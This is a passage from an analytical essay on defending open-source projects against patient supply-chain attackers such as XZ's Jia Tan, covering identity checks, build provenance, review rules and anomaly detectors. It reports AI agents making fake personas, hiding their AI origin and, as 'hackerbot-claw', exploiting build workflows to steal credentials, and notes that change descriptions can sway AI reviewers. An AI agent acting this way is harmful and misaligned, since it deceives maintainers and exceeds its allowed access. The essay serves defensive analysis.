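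None of this applies to vouches that someone has earned. By mid-2022, Collin would have had good reason to vouch for Jia Tan, and a shared list would have passed that recommendation to other projects. With Vouch alone, reviewers at those projects would still have had to read Jia Tan's code. But if the vouch had led them to read it less carefully, the list would have made a second attack easier.

### One account per person

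The most direct answer to Douceur is to supply the authority he says is missing. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person with no other account in the same system. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier was an early design of this kind.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. It adds that the certifying authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so. Yu and colleagues suggest using government-issued numbers, such as those on driving licences, but list several drawbacks. People around the world may not agree on whom to trust, and a single authority gives attackers a single target. Asking for sensitive documents may also drive away many honest users. Losing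 them could seriously harm volunteer projects that depend on help from strangers.

If such a system worked, Sybil identities would be much harder to create. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test could not have created "Lena Brandt" in an afternoon, and anyone who wanted several voices to press a tired maintainer would have to recruit several people. Bans would also last, which in Friedman and Resnick's model removes the need to penalise newcomers. But mistaken bans would last just as long, so the system would need a fair way to appeal.

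Real people can still lend or sell their support. He and colleagues describe users who trade stars and a company that offered gifts for them. All of these accounts could have passed a personhood check. A credential can also pass to someone else, and an AI agent can work under its owner's credential. Yu and colleagues note that attackers already get around puzzles meant for humans by posting them on other websites for visitors to solve.

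Proof of personhood limits how many identities someone can have, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker from building a reputation under one identity. The account that published the XZ backdoor would have needed only one credential, which a real person could have obtained honestly before starting work on the project.

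## What can provenance prove about a contribution?

A personhood credential would have shown that a real person ran the Jia Tan account, but it would have shown nothing about the files that person published. Provenance is evidence about the files, and much of it comes as attestations, which are signed statements about a particular file or change. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it".

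### Signatures, builds and logs

A signed commit shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this edit. That is much better evidence than the author name, which anyone can type. But someone who steals the key can also sign with it.

Most users install a file that a build process made from the source code. The service that ran the build issues a build attestation, which records the source and instructions it used. An industry standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this evidence. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist, and forging it is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing key.

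Many projects sign through Sigstore, a free service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation. Sigstore's *Overview* explains that it uses short-lived keys, so developers don't have to look after a permanent key. The build gets a token proving its identity, for example as the release process of a GitHub project. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The build signs the file and can then throw the key away.

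Sigstore also records each signature in a public append-only log, where nobody can quietly change or delete old entries. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it includes proof that the log contains it. Maintainers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that alerts them. Like the registry notices proposed as part of a waiting period, these alerts help against a stolen account but not against a maintainer who turns malicious.

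A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If independent builders all get the same result, it is unlikely that someone tampered with one builder's machine. SLSA doesn't require this, partly because some software is hard to build reproducibly. It also warns that builders who run the same software may share the same weakness. And if the source contains a backdoor, every builder will reproduce it.

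### One release from pull request to installation

Suppose someone fixes a bug in an npm package and the fix goes into the next release. An automated gatekeeper could verify much of this process.

| Step | What the gatekeeper can verify by itself | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor submits the fix | Which account sent it, and whether the signature matches a registered key | The contributor's intentions |
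| Reviewers approve it | That two authorised accounts approved the final version | Whether two people run those accounts, and whether either read the code |
| A hosted service builds the release | That the attestation is genuine and names the expected source and instructions | Whether the source is harmless |
| npm receives the release | That it came from the release process the maintainer authorised, and that a malware scan has finished | What the scan missed |
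| An outsider repeats the build | Whether the two files are identical | The reason for any difference |
| A user installs the release | That the log contains the signature, and that the project's identity hasn't changed | Whether any change of identity is honest |

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced the restriction of npm publishing to an authorised release process. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a staged release only after the malware scan is complete.

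Most of these checks need something to compare the evidence with. A gate that checks only whether a package has a valid attestation will accept a package built from any source. PyPI suggests recording which project produced earlier releases, so that a release from a different project, or one with no attestation, stands out.

An attacker who gets inside the expected build can pass even this comparison. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers' code had run inside the project's own build service and taken its publishing credential. The attestations were valid and named the right project, source and release process. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid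 provenance.

The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the TanStack attack, while npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument rests on specific details of the attack, which depended on one build contaminating another and on a build reaching the signing identity. A simple alert about packages from failed builds could also have exposed the attack within minutes, because both builds that published the malicious files ended in failure.

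### XZ under the same checks

Signatures would not have stopped the XZ attack, because Jia Tan had authority to merge changes and publish releases. A signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from Jia Tan. The blog Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar point about the compromise of Axios, a JavaScript package. The attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session, so provenance would still have identified the maintainer as the source.

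Comparing the release files with the public source could have flagged the altered build script, which was only in the release. Since XZ's releases normally contained extra generated files, a useful check would have built a new package from the public source and compared its contents with the release. The packaging tools would have added the usual copy of the script, which differed from Jia Tan's altered copy. Both packages would have needed the same versions of those tools to avoid false alarms.

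The rebuild would have had to start from the public source. Several builders who started from Jia Tan's release files could have produced the same backdoored program, and their matching results would have looked reassuring. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Arch Linux switched to building XZ directly from the public source on the day Freund warned the distributions. Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change two days later.

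XZ could also have had a hosted service build its releases and told users to reject any without that service's attestation. SLSA argues that this would have blocked the route used against event-stream, where the attacker published a version of flatmap-stream containing malicious code that was not in its source.

One objection is that the attacker would have adapted. Jia Tan could have merged the altered script into the public source, where the backdoor's main code was already hidden among the test files. Jia Tan probably knew about such checks, having sent a patch for an apparent reproducible-build problem in November 2021. Publishing a change also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully, as the overlooked Landlock typo shows.

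The comparison would still have made the attack harder to hide. SLSA says it can't directly stop a malicious producer, but it can force harmful code into the public source, where others have a chance to find it. Jia Tan kept the script out of the source, which suggests that putting it there seemed riskier.

The test files could also have exposed the backdoor. On 9 March 2024, Jia Tan replaced the two that contained it and said the new versions used a constant seed, a fixed starting value for random data, to make them easier to reproduce. A project could have insisted on seeing the program that generated them and run it to check that it produced the same files. Requiring this for every test file would have been awkward for XZ, because many of its legitimate ones were made by hand, without such a program.

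### Who counts as the second approver?

Build attestations take the source as given. SLSA (2025) added rules for the source itself in version 1.2, the current specification. Source Level 1 requires a version control system, which records each change. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and evidence of who made each change. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the project's own rules, such as requiring certain tests to pass. Level 4 requires two trusted people to approve every change to a protected part of the project. Their approval applies only to the final version, so an attacker can't get a harmless draft approved and then alter it.

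A trusted author counts as one of the two required people, so an attacker who is the author has to fool only one honest person. If a reviewer misses a well-hidden flaw half the time, the attacker has an even chance of success. Requiring two reviewers besides the author would reduce that to one in four, as long as the reviewers miss flaws independently of each other.

In XZ, the only possible second approver was Lasse Collin. Requiring two-person approval would have stopped Jia Tan from merging changes alone, but Collin would have had to review test files that nobody could read by eye. He also wouldn't have seen the altered script, because it was never in the source repository. Two-person approval therefore also needs a check that the release matches what the two people approved.

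SLSA acknowledges that it does not address reviewers who collude, approve changes without reading them or miss a disguised flaw. Its review rule was controversial within the SLSA community, as SLSA (2025) noted while developing it. With this rule, a project with one maintainer, such as event-stream under Dominic Tarr, would have to find another trusted person or make no changes.

An attacker could use Sybil identities to get around two-person review, submitting a change from one trusted account and approving it from another. Under SLSA, projects should ensure that nobody controls several accounts with review rights, but SLSA also supports pseudonymous contributors and doesn't explain how to check whether two pseudonyms belong to the same person. Requiring two trusted accounts still makes the attack harder, because both must earn authority in the project. The strangers who pressed Collin to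 share control of XZ had no such authority, so their approval would not have counted.

Bots are an easier way to get a second account. SLSA warns about people who have review rights and can also control a bot that has them. An AI reviewer could easily be such a bot, and a maintainer who can edit its instructions may be able to decide its vote as well as their own.

Under SLSA's definitions, an AI reviewer can't be the second approver, because a "trusted person" is a human. But a project may let a "trusted robot" merge changes without two human reviewers if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. Protecting the code isn't enough for an AI reviewer, because the attacker writes the description of the change, and Melo and colleagues found that this description could alter a reviewer's verdict. An AI reviewer is safer as an extra check that can block a change but whose approval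 never replaces a person's.

### When npm trusted the wrong repository

Attackers can exploit the provenance system itself. Trusted publishing on npm lets a maintainer name a GitHub repository as the authorised source of a package. Until October 2026, npm identified a newly authorised repository by its name instead of its permanent GitHub ID number. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that whoever claimed the name could then publish new versions of the package.

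An attacker could inherit the trust the maintainer had placed in a name, without needing a reputation or a stolen password. The malicious release would have carried a valid attestation, and a user who compared repository names with the maintainer's settings would have seen nothing wrong. GitHub's tokens already included the permanent ID numbers, but npm wasn't checking them.

The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or only several hundred each on average. It reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. New authorisations now expire after 48 hours unless the project publishes something, and the first successful release ties the authorisation to the permanent number. GitHub's statement to Zorz did not make clear whether GitHub had also applied the fix to projects that published before the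 change.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) says the flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package, a condition that Zorz doesn't mention. This narrower scope is more consistent with the fix, which expires unused authorisations. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

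Bloom has a commercial interest in the subject. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) mentions that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. The flaw is not in doubt, because GitHub validated the report and changed npm. But Bloom itself counted the exposed packages and estimated that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer. That estimate is based on data from dozens of organisations and may not hold elsewhere.

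### Labels for work by AI agents

Projects had no common rule on AI agents in 2026. Matplotlib refused their contributions, for example, while AutoGPT accepted them with conditions. Such rules work only if someone knows that an agent is involved, and Kai Gritun's GitHub profile didn't disclose that.

A full label would record that an agent made the change, which model it used and who operates it. A platform can verify that an agent made the change if the agent works through a service the platform recognises. It can verify the operator's account, but not necessarily the person behind it. If the operator has to confirm the label from their own login, the project also knows that the account accepts responsibility. Confirming the model would take a signed record from the company that runs it, and the contributor could still have edited the code afterwards.

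The claim that no AI was involved is the hardest to verify. Someone can copy an agent's code into their own editor and submit it under their own name, and a signature would show only that they submitted it. SLSA's rules distinguish people from robots, but an agent that uses a person's login appears in the records as that person.

In practice, most labels are self-declared. SLSA's article on the TanStack attack ends with a note that Claude helped write it. Readers can't check this, but they have little reason to doubt it because SLSA gains nothing by inventing it. An attacker who expects closer scrutiny of agents' work has good reason to leave the label off. If a project later proves the omission was deliberate, it has grounds to remove the contributor.

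A label also needs to stay in place. SLSA describes an optional control that prevents anyone from editing the discussion of a change after the project accepts the change. That would preserve a label on merged work, but it would not have stopped the agent in the AI Security Institute's test, which rewrote its pull request while people were still deciding whether to trust it.

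## Can anomaly detection catch a trusted contributor who turns?

Signatures and labels can't show a contributor's intent, but a project's history records what each account did and when. An anomaly detector searches that history for departures from normal behaviour. An account may stand out because it is new, works at odd hours or suddenly spreads into many parts of a project. Relations between accounts may also look abnormal, for instance when several unknown people endorse the same contributor within a month. A change may stand out because it touches files its author has never edited or doesn't fit its stated purpose.

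These signals work best when someone new takes over an old account. In 2021, an attacker impersonated a maintainer of PHP, a programming language for websites, and added a backdoor disguised as a typo fix. *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* (Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues, 2023) notes that the commit arrived at about six in the morning, while the maintainer's previous 20 had all come after six in the evening. A contributor who turns is still the same person with the same habits, so a detector has much less evidence to use.

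### Jia Tan and five honest people

The most direct test on a patient attacker is *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, SANS Institute, May 2025). Nealon collected public GitHub data on XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects, all connected to a core component of many Linux systems, and looked for other people who behaved like Jia Tan.

One measure was how soon contributors began merging their own pull requests without anyone else's review. Of the 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had done this at least once. Nealon kept those who had joined in the past four years and first did this within two years of their first commit. Removing a few records with inconsistent dates left four names. The other measure was whether someone had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its history. Applying the same four-year filter also left four names.

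| Contributor | Time to first unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | Share of commits | Share of history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 24 | 17.4% | 12.5% | The XZ attacker |
| A | 2 months | 43 | 6.9% | 4.7% | Took over the project after meeting the previous maintainer |
| B | 7 months | 7 | Not flagged | Not flagged | A long-term contributor whose old email address wasn't linked to the account |
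| C | 20 months | 3 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Used an email address from the same company as the maintainer |
| D | Not flagged | Not flagged | 7.2% | 16.7% | A listed maintainer |
| E | Not flagged | Not flagged | 18.4% | 18.3% | A listed maintainer and known long-term contributor |

The measures separate Jia Tan from most contributors, but not from people who take over a project honestly. Contributor A gained control faster than Jia Tan and merged more changes without review. A meeting in person and a confirmed employer cleared Contributor A, and neither appears in the commit data.

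Nealon considers both measures viable warning signs because they flag so few contributors. That is fair, and the first measure could have raised an alarm in December 2022, about 14 months before the backdoor. But Nealon chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and Jia Tan was the only known attacker in the data, so the study can't show how many other attackers these measures would catch. Nealon also warns investigators not to assume malice, since honest contributors may use an alias or have little presence elsewhere online.

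### Time zones and working hours

Each commit normally records the time zone of the computer that made it. Defected is a tool that looks for contributors whose time zone keeps changing. Its write-up, *The XZ Utils backdoor*, describes a run on 2,676 XZ commits that flagged three people. Lasse Collin, the project's founder, had 36 time zone changes, Jia Tan had 14, and a developer with only nine commits had four.

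The tool's documentation treats Collin and the third developer as false alarms and warns that it is now "easy to understand the whole story after the fact". Anyone who ran the tool in 2023 would have found Collin at the top of the list, with no reason in the data to investigate Jia Tan instead. Many of Collin's time zone changes may have come from daylight saving time rather than travel, since it shifts a person's recorded time zone twice a year, or about 30 times in 15 years.

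Jia Tan's commits seemed more incriminating on closer inspection. On 27 June 2023, two commits just over an hour apart carried time zones five hours apart, which Defected classes as physically impossible travel. In the mailing list discussion *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) suspected that the odd time zones came from visits to an intelligence agency. But such jumps may have an innocent explanation. Hess (2024) replied that Collin had applied many of those commits himself, so they may carry his time zone. Colomar agreed that this could explain some of them.

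Working hours also gave a possible clue. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, Jia Tan's malicious commits in February and March 2024 fell outside the account's earlier working hours. Securelist suggests that a second person may have used the account, a team may have run it, or Jia Tan may have been in a hurry, but it can't tell which. The signal would have come late, at most a day before the first harmful release.

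The way accounts interacted could have given an earlier warning. ReversingLabs, a software security company, lists pressure from previously unknown accounts as a sign of coordinated manipulation, and notes that fake developer accounts tend to be both new and very active. Previously unknown accounts pressed Collin to share control in 2022, almost two years before the backdoor, but honest users of a neglected project can also be unknown and apply pressure. Nealon leaves detecting such pressure on mailing lists to future research, so there is no detection rate for this method.

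### Unusual changes from trusted people

*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents an early tool for detecting suspicious commits automatically. The tool applies rules to the commit's record and ignores the code's contents. For example, it checks whether the commit touches sensitive files such as build settings, whether it is unusually large for the project or the author, and whether the author has edited those files before. It flags only commits that break enough of the rules.

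In 100 JavaScript projects with no known attacks, the tool flagged fewer than 5% of commits in 99 projects and fewer than 1% in 56. It caught the malicious commit in eight of 15 projects known to contain one. Four of the seven misses were in projects with five commits or fewer, which had hardly any history to show what was normal. All seven missed commits came from contributors the tool had rated as trusted.

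That is a serious weakness for catching a trusted contributor who turns, and it partly results from the design. An untrusted author counts as one broken rule, so the same commit is less likely to raise an alarm when it comes from someone with a good record. Gonzalez and colleagues reasonably included trust to spare maintainers needless alarms, but it gives a patient attacker some of the same benefit as a reputation score.

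The test also contained few attackers of this kind. Thirteen of the 15 projects were infected with the same malware, which spreads through build files, so the people who committed it were probably victims. The event-stream takeover is more relevant. The tool rated the attacker as trusted but still flagged the commit that added flatmap-stream, because it changed two sensitive files and more files than usual for that author. The tool also flagged ten other commits in the project, none of which looked suspicious on inspection. Flatmap-stream was still harmless at that point, so to catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to question why the project needed an unknown package.

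Ganz and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a neural network that learns how developers, commits and files normally relate in a project, then flags commits that depart from the pattern. It found 15 of 19 real backdoors (78.9%) and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless commits. The test included 6,656 commits, so that rate means roughly 47 false alarms, about three for each backdoor found. *Can You Trust the Commit?*, a talk by Shree comparing the two methods, notes that a rebuilt version of the 2021 tool found five of the same 19. Kokkonis and colleagues add that many of the 19 cases were student projects infected by one worm, so this test too provides little evidence about trusted people who turn.

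Their own tool, Lily (2026), checks what a change makes the program do, regardless of who wrote it. It runs the new version on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm only if an input triggers a combination of these requests that is abnormal for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce from the same input. In one example, a username containing a smiley face opened a hidden way into a file server, and Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

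Lily detected backdoored commits in 90% of test runs and raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless ones. For whole releases, which contain many changes at once, it detected 83% and had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. It needed both conditions, because either one alone raised false alarms in at least 10% of runs on harmless commits. Only three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks, and Kokkonis and colleagues do not include XZ among the incidents Lily would have prevented. Still, this approach suits the problem better than the others because it does not treat a change more leniently when its author has a good record.

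### Datadog and hackerbot-claw

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses language models to screen almost 10,000 pull requests a week. Its system, BewAIre, classifies each change as malicious or benign and gives a written reason. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would be about 1,000 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. Six months of work on the instructions and test examples cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week.

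Datadog reported these figures for its own tool, which it also offers to customers. It lists the 0.03% among its results on a test set of hundreds of pull requests, but a set that small can't measure a rate of one in 3,300. The overall accuracy of more than 99.3% is high partly because most of the examples were harmless. Datadog also gives a fairer figure of just over 93.5%, the average of the tool's accuracy on malicious changes and its accuracy on harmless ones. If BewAIre passed nearly all the harmless changes, it caught about 87% of the malicious ones.

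In a later version, a cheap model screens every change and a more capable one investigates any that look suspicious. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, reports that the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. A detector that wrongly flags 0.4% of changes could still produce no false alarms in a test of that size by luck, but it would produce about 40 a week if it screened 10,000 changes a week.

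BewAIre faced a real attack on 27 February 2026. An account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, was trying to run its own code on the machines that serve open source projects. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine projects over four days. The Open Source Security Foundation warned of the campaign in an advisory by Robinson (2026), *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the attacker stole a credential that allowed changes to the code of one popular project.

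BewAIre flagged both pull requests sent to one Datadog project, the first within 33 seconds, but the attacker's code had already run 16 seconds before that alarm. The first attempt failed. The second came 18 minutes later and worked, and the attacker used it to add a harmless commit on a separate branch. Hamsen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker exploited one of their workflows, and they say the damage was contained because Datadog had restricted what automated jobs may change and which secrets they can read.

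The attacker had also built no reputation. The account was seven days old with no followers, and BewAIre's second stage flagged both facts as typical of a throwaway attacker account. Jia Tan's account was three years old when the backdoor appeared and had hundreds of accepted commits. BewAIre's second stage can look up a contributor's history, so a patient attacker's record might count in their favour, as it could with any AI reviewer. Doutre and colleagues call the system "not foolproof", and its success against hackerbot-claw is weak evidence of how it would handle a trusted maintainer.

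### Nine right alarms in a thousand

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 contributors are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. It will flag nine attackers and about 1,000 honest contributors, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will be attackers.

An alarm still raises the chance that a given contributor is an attacker from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That is a good reason to have a second person read the contributor's next change to the login code, but a very poor reason for a ban. Banning everyone flagged would remove about 1,000 honest people to stop nine attackers, and would miss the tenth.

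Reducing the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last attacker. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest people, it would raise about 109 alarms, and nine would still be correct. At 0.01%, about half would be correct. These figures depend on the invented number of attackers, and nobody knows the real number.

When attackers are rarer, a larger share of alarms is false, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. *MalTotal* (2026) scanned about 120,000 code repositories for malware and flagged 1,553, of which 502 were false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless repositories, but two thirds of its alarms were still correct because nearly one in a hundred repositories was malicious. With the same false-alarm rate and ten attackers among 100,000 people, there would be about 400 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

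Combining signals can remove most false alarms if the signals are independent. A second, independent detector with the same accuracy, applied to the 1,009 flagged people, would flag about eight attackers and ten honest contributors. But signals about people are rarely independent. Contributor A appeared on both of Nealon's lists only because they had quickly taken over a project, and a third measure of the same thing would not have helped.

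Attackers differ from honest contributors in their intent, but security practitioners at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) said that intent can only be inferred from what a commit does. One participant suggested assuming that any commit might be malicious, whoever wrote it. Few volunteer projects have enough reviewers to check every commit that way, but an anomaly signal can at least help them decide which changes to review more closely.

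### Unfair flags and measures that attackers know

Some contributors are more likely than others to set off false alarms. Newcomers have new accounts and no history with any file, so they do almost everything for the first time. Gonzalez and colleagues insist that this must not make them automatically suspect, and participants in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) noted that new developers appear naturally and that a lack of reputation does not necessarily indicate malice. People who change jobs may start using a new email address, work at different hours and move to an unfamiliar part of the code in the same week. Contributor B came under suspicion merely because of an old address. A tool that checks for regular hours may also flag people who travel, care for children or work night shifts.

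Another risk is that people may treat time zones as a clue to nationality. Margin Research's *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (2025) says that time-zone data can occasionally help identify a country, but argues against reducing the threat to where contributors live. Some companies go further and judge people by association. Strider, which sells intelligence on foreign threats, published a report on "high-risk" contributors that highlighted one developer's former job at a Russian company under US sanctions. A project may want to know a contributor's past employer before giving them control of its releases, but a past employer is not evidence that the person has done anything wrong.

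A closer review does limited harm to someone flagged unfairly if it is brief and private and the flag expires. A public label could follow an honest volunteer to other projects, as could a mistaken denouncement on a shared Vouch list. Even private alarms mean more unpaid work for a sole maintainer like Collin.

Anomaly signals also become less useful once attackers know them. Attackers have a reason to change whatever a detector measures, while honest contributors mostly don't know or care that it exists. If the detector in the example caught only 30% of attackers and still flagged 1% of honest people, about three of its 1,003 alarms would point to attackers. Signals are most likely to stay useful if they are tied to something the attack requires, such as gaining the power to publish releases or making the program do something new.

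Keeping the measures secret would slow this decline, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. Gonzalez and colleagues designed their alarms to list every broken rule so that a maintainer could quickly judge whether to act. A wrongly flagged contributor needs the same information to object. A project could publish its rules and also give a random sample of unflagged changes the same close review as flagged ones. That would show roughly how much the detector was missing, and being picked for review would no longer mean that a contributor was under suspicion.
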